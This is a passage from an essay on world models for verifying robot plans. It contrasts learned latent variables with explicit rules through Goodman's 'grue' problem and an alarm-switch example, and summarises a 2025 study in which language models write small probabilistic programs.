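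A learned latent state can easily contain variables like w, because ordinary training for prediction doesn't favour variables like "the door is open" over them. GateL0RD's penalty on changes is a partial, practical answer to Fodor. It pushes training towards variables that rarely change in the recordings, but those variables may not stay as stable in new situations.

Nelson Goodman had raised the same difficulty about induction. He defined "grue" as green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Green emeralds examined before that date fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", so the same observations support opposite predictions. The alarm's switch raises this problem in practice, because recordings made only with the switch off cannot show what happens when it is on. A programmer who relies on them to write the rule "opening the door leaves the alarm quiet" has no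 better evidence for it than a network that learns it.

Because an explicit rule is about something specific, the programmer can also ask why it should be true and open the door's casing to see whether a wire runs to the alarm. If there is no wire, and no other way for the door to affect the alarm, that is a reason to believe the alarm's state will persist which no number of quiet recordings could provide. The advantage of explicit models is therefore that they make it easier to look for a justification, although they do not supply one.

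### Small models built on demand

If learned models are good at picking out what is relevant and explicit models are good at exact reasoning, engineers could combine the two. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) proposes that human minds do something similar and describes a system built to test the idea. In this system, a language model selects the variables relevant to a question and writes a small probabilistic program about them. A standard inference algorithm then computes the answer.

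In principle, a reasoner should answer question τ using all its background knowledge K. That is usually too much to compute, so the system uses a relevant part of it, K′, and builds a model M from that part. It assumes that the answer A has nearly the same probability each time:

P(A | M) ≈ P(A | τ, K′) ≈ P(A | τ, K).

The program is built in four steps:

1. The language model translates the observations and questions into code, with placeholders for functions that do not exist yet.
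2. It writes a fuller description of the situation, with background knowledge that the question left out. For a canoe race, this might include that stronger athletes tend to row faster.
3. It lists the variables and which of them depend on which.
4. It writes the complete program, including a definition for every placeholder.

At each stage, the system generates several candidates, scores them and keeps the best.

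Wong and colleagues compared the system with people on short stories about sport. The first experiment used detailed stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon, and required judgments such as how strong an athlete was and who would win the next match. In the second, the stories named the relevant variables, but readers had to work out how they affected each other. The third added remarks from other participants, whom the researchers had asked for new facts that would change their predictions, and no fixed model could have contained variables for all of these facts in advance.

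In all three experiments, the system matched human judgments better than the same language model did on its own, whether the model answered directly or reasoned step by step. This is good evidence that the division of labour works for ordinary reasoning. It is weaker evidence that it would work for verification, because the experiments measured agreement with people, and the system can agree with people when both overlook the same variable. The third experiment also stated the unexpected facts in the text, so the system did not have to discover them.

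For the storeroom, the main advantage of a language model is that its training text includes material about alarms. It may well suggest a switch that arms the alarm and a contact on the door, even if neither appears in any recording. This improves on a latent model trained only on the robot's own images, and on a programmer who knows little about alarms. Engineers can read the resulting program, and a verifier can check a plan against it.

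The weak point is the second ≈ in the formula, which holds only if everything outside K′ makes almost no difference. This plays the same role as the STRIPS assumption that unlisted facts stay the same, and Wong and colleagues do not bound the error. Their theory also favours models that are useful relative to the computation they require, which suits a person making a quick guess about a canoe race. A verifier should keep a variable when in doubt, because leaving out one that matters can invalidate the proof, whereas keeping an unnecessary one only takes extra time.

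Engineers could therefore ask for many drafts and keep every variable that appears in any of them. If each draft had a 10% chance of omitting the switch, and the omissions were independent, five drafts would all omit it only once in 100,000 attempts. But drafts from one language model share its training data and tend to omit the same things, so the real chance that all five omit the switch could be much closer to 10%. Drafts from different models, and from people who install alarms, would probably help more.

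The suggestions are also useful as a list of experiments. If a draft mentions a switch, an engineer can flip it in a test building, open the door and see whether the program predicts what happens. The language model only has to suggest the switch. It doesn't have to be right about the alarm, because the test provides the evidence that a verifier needs.
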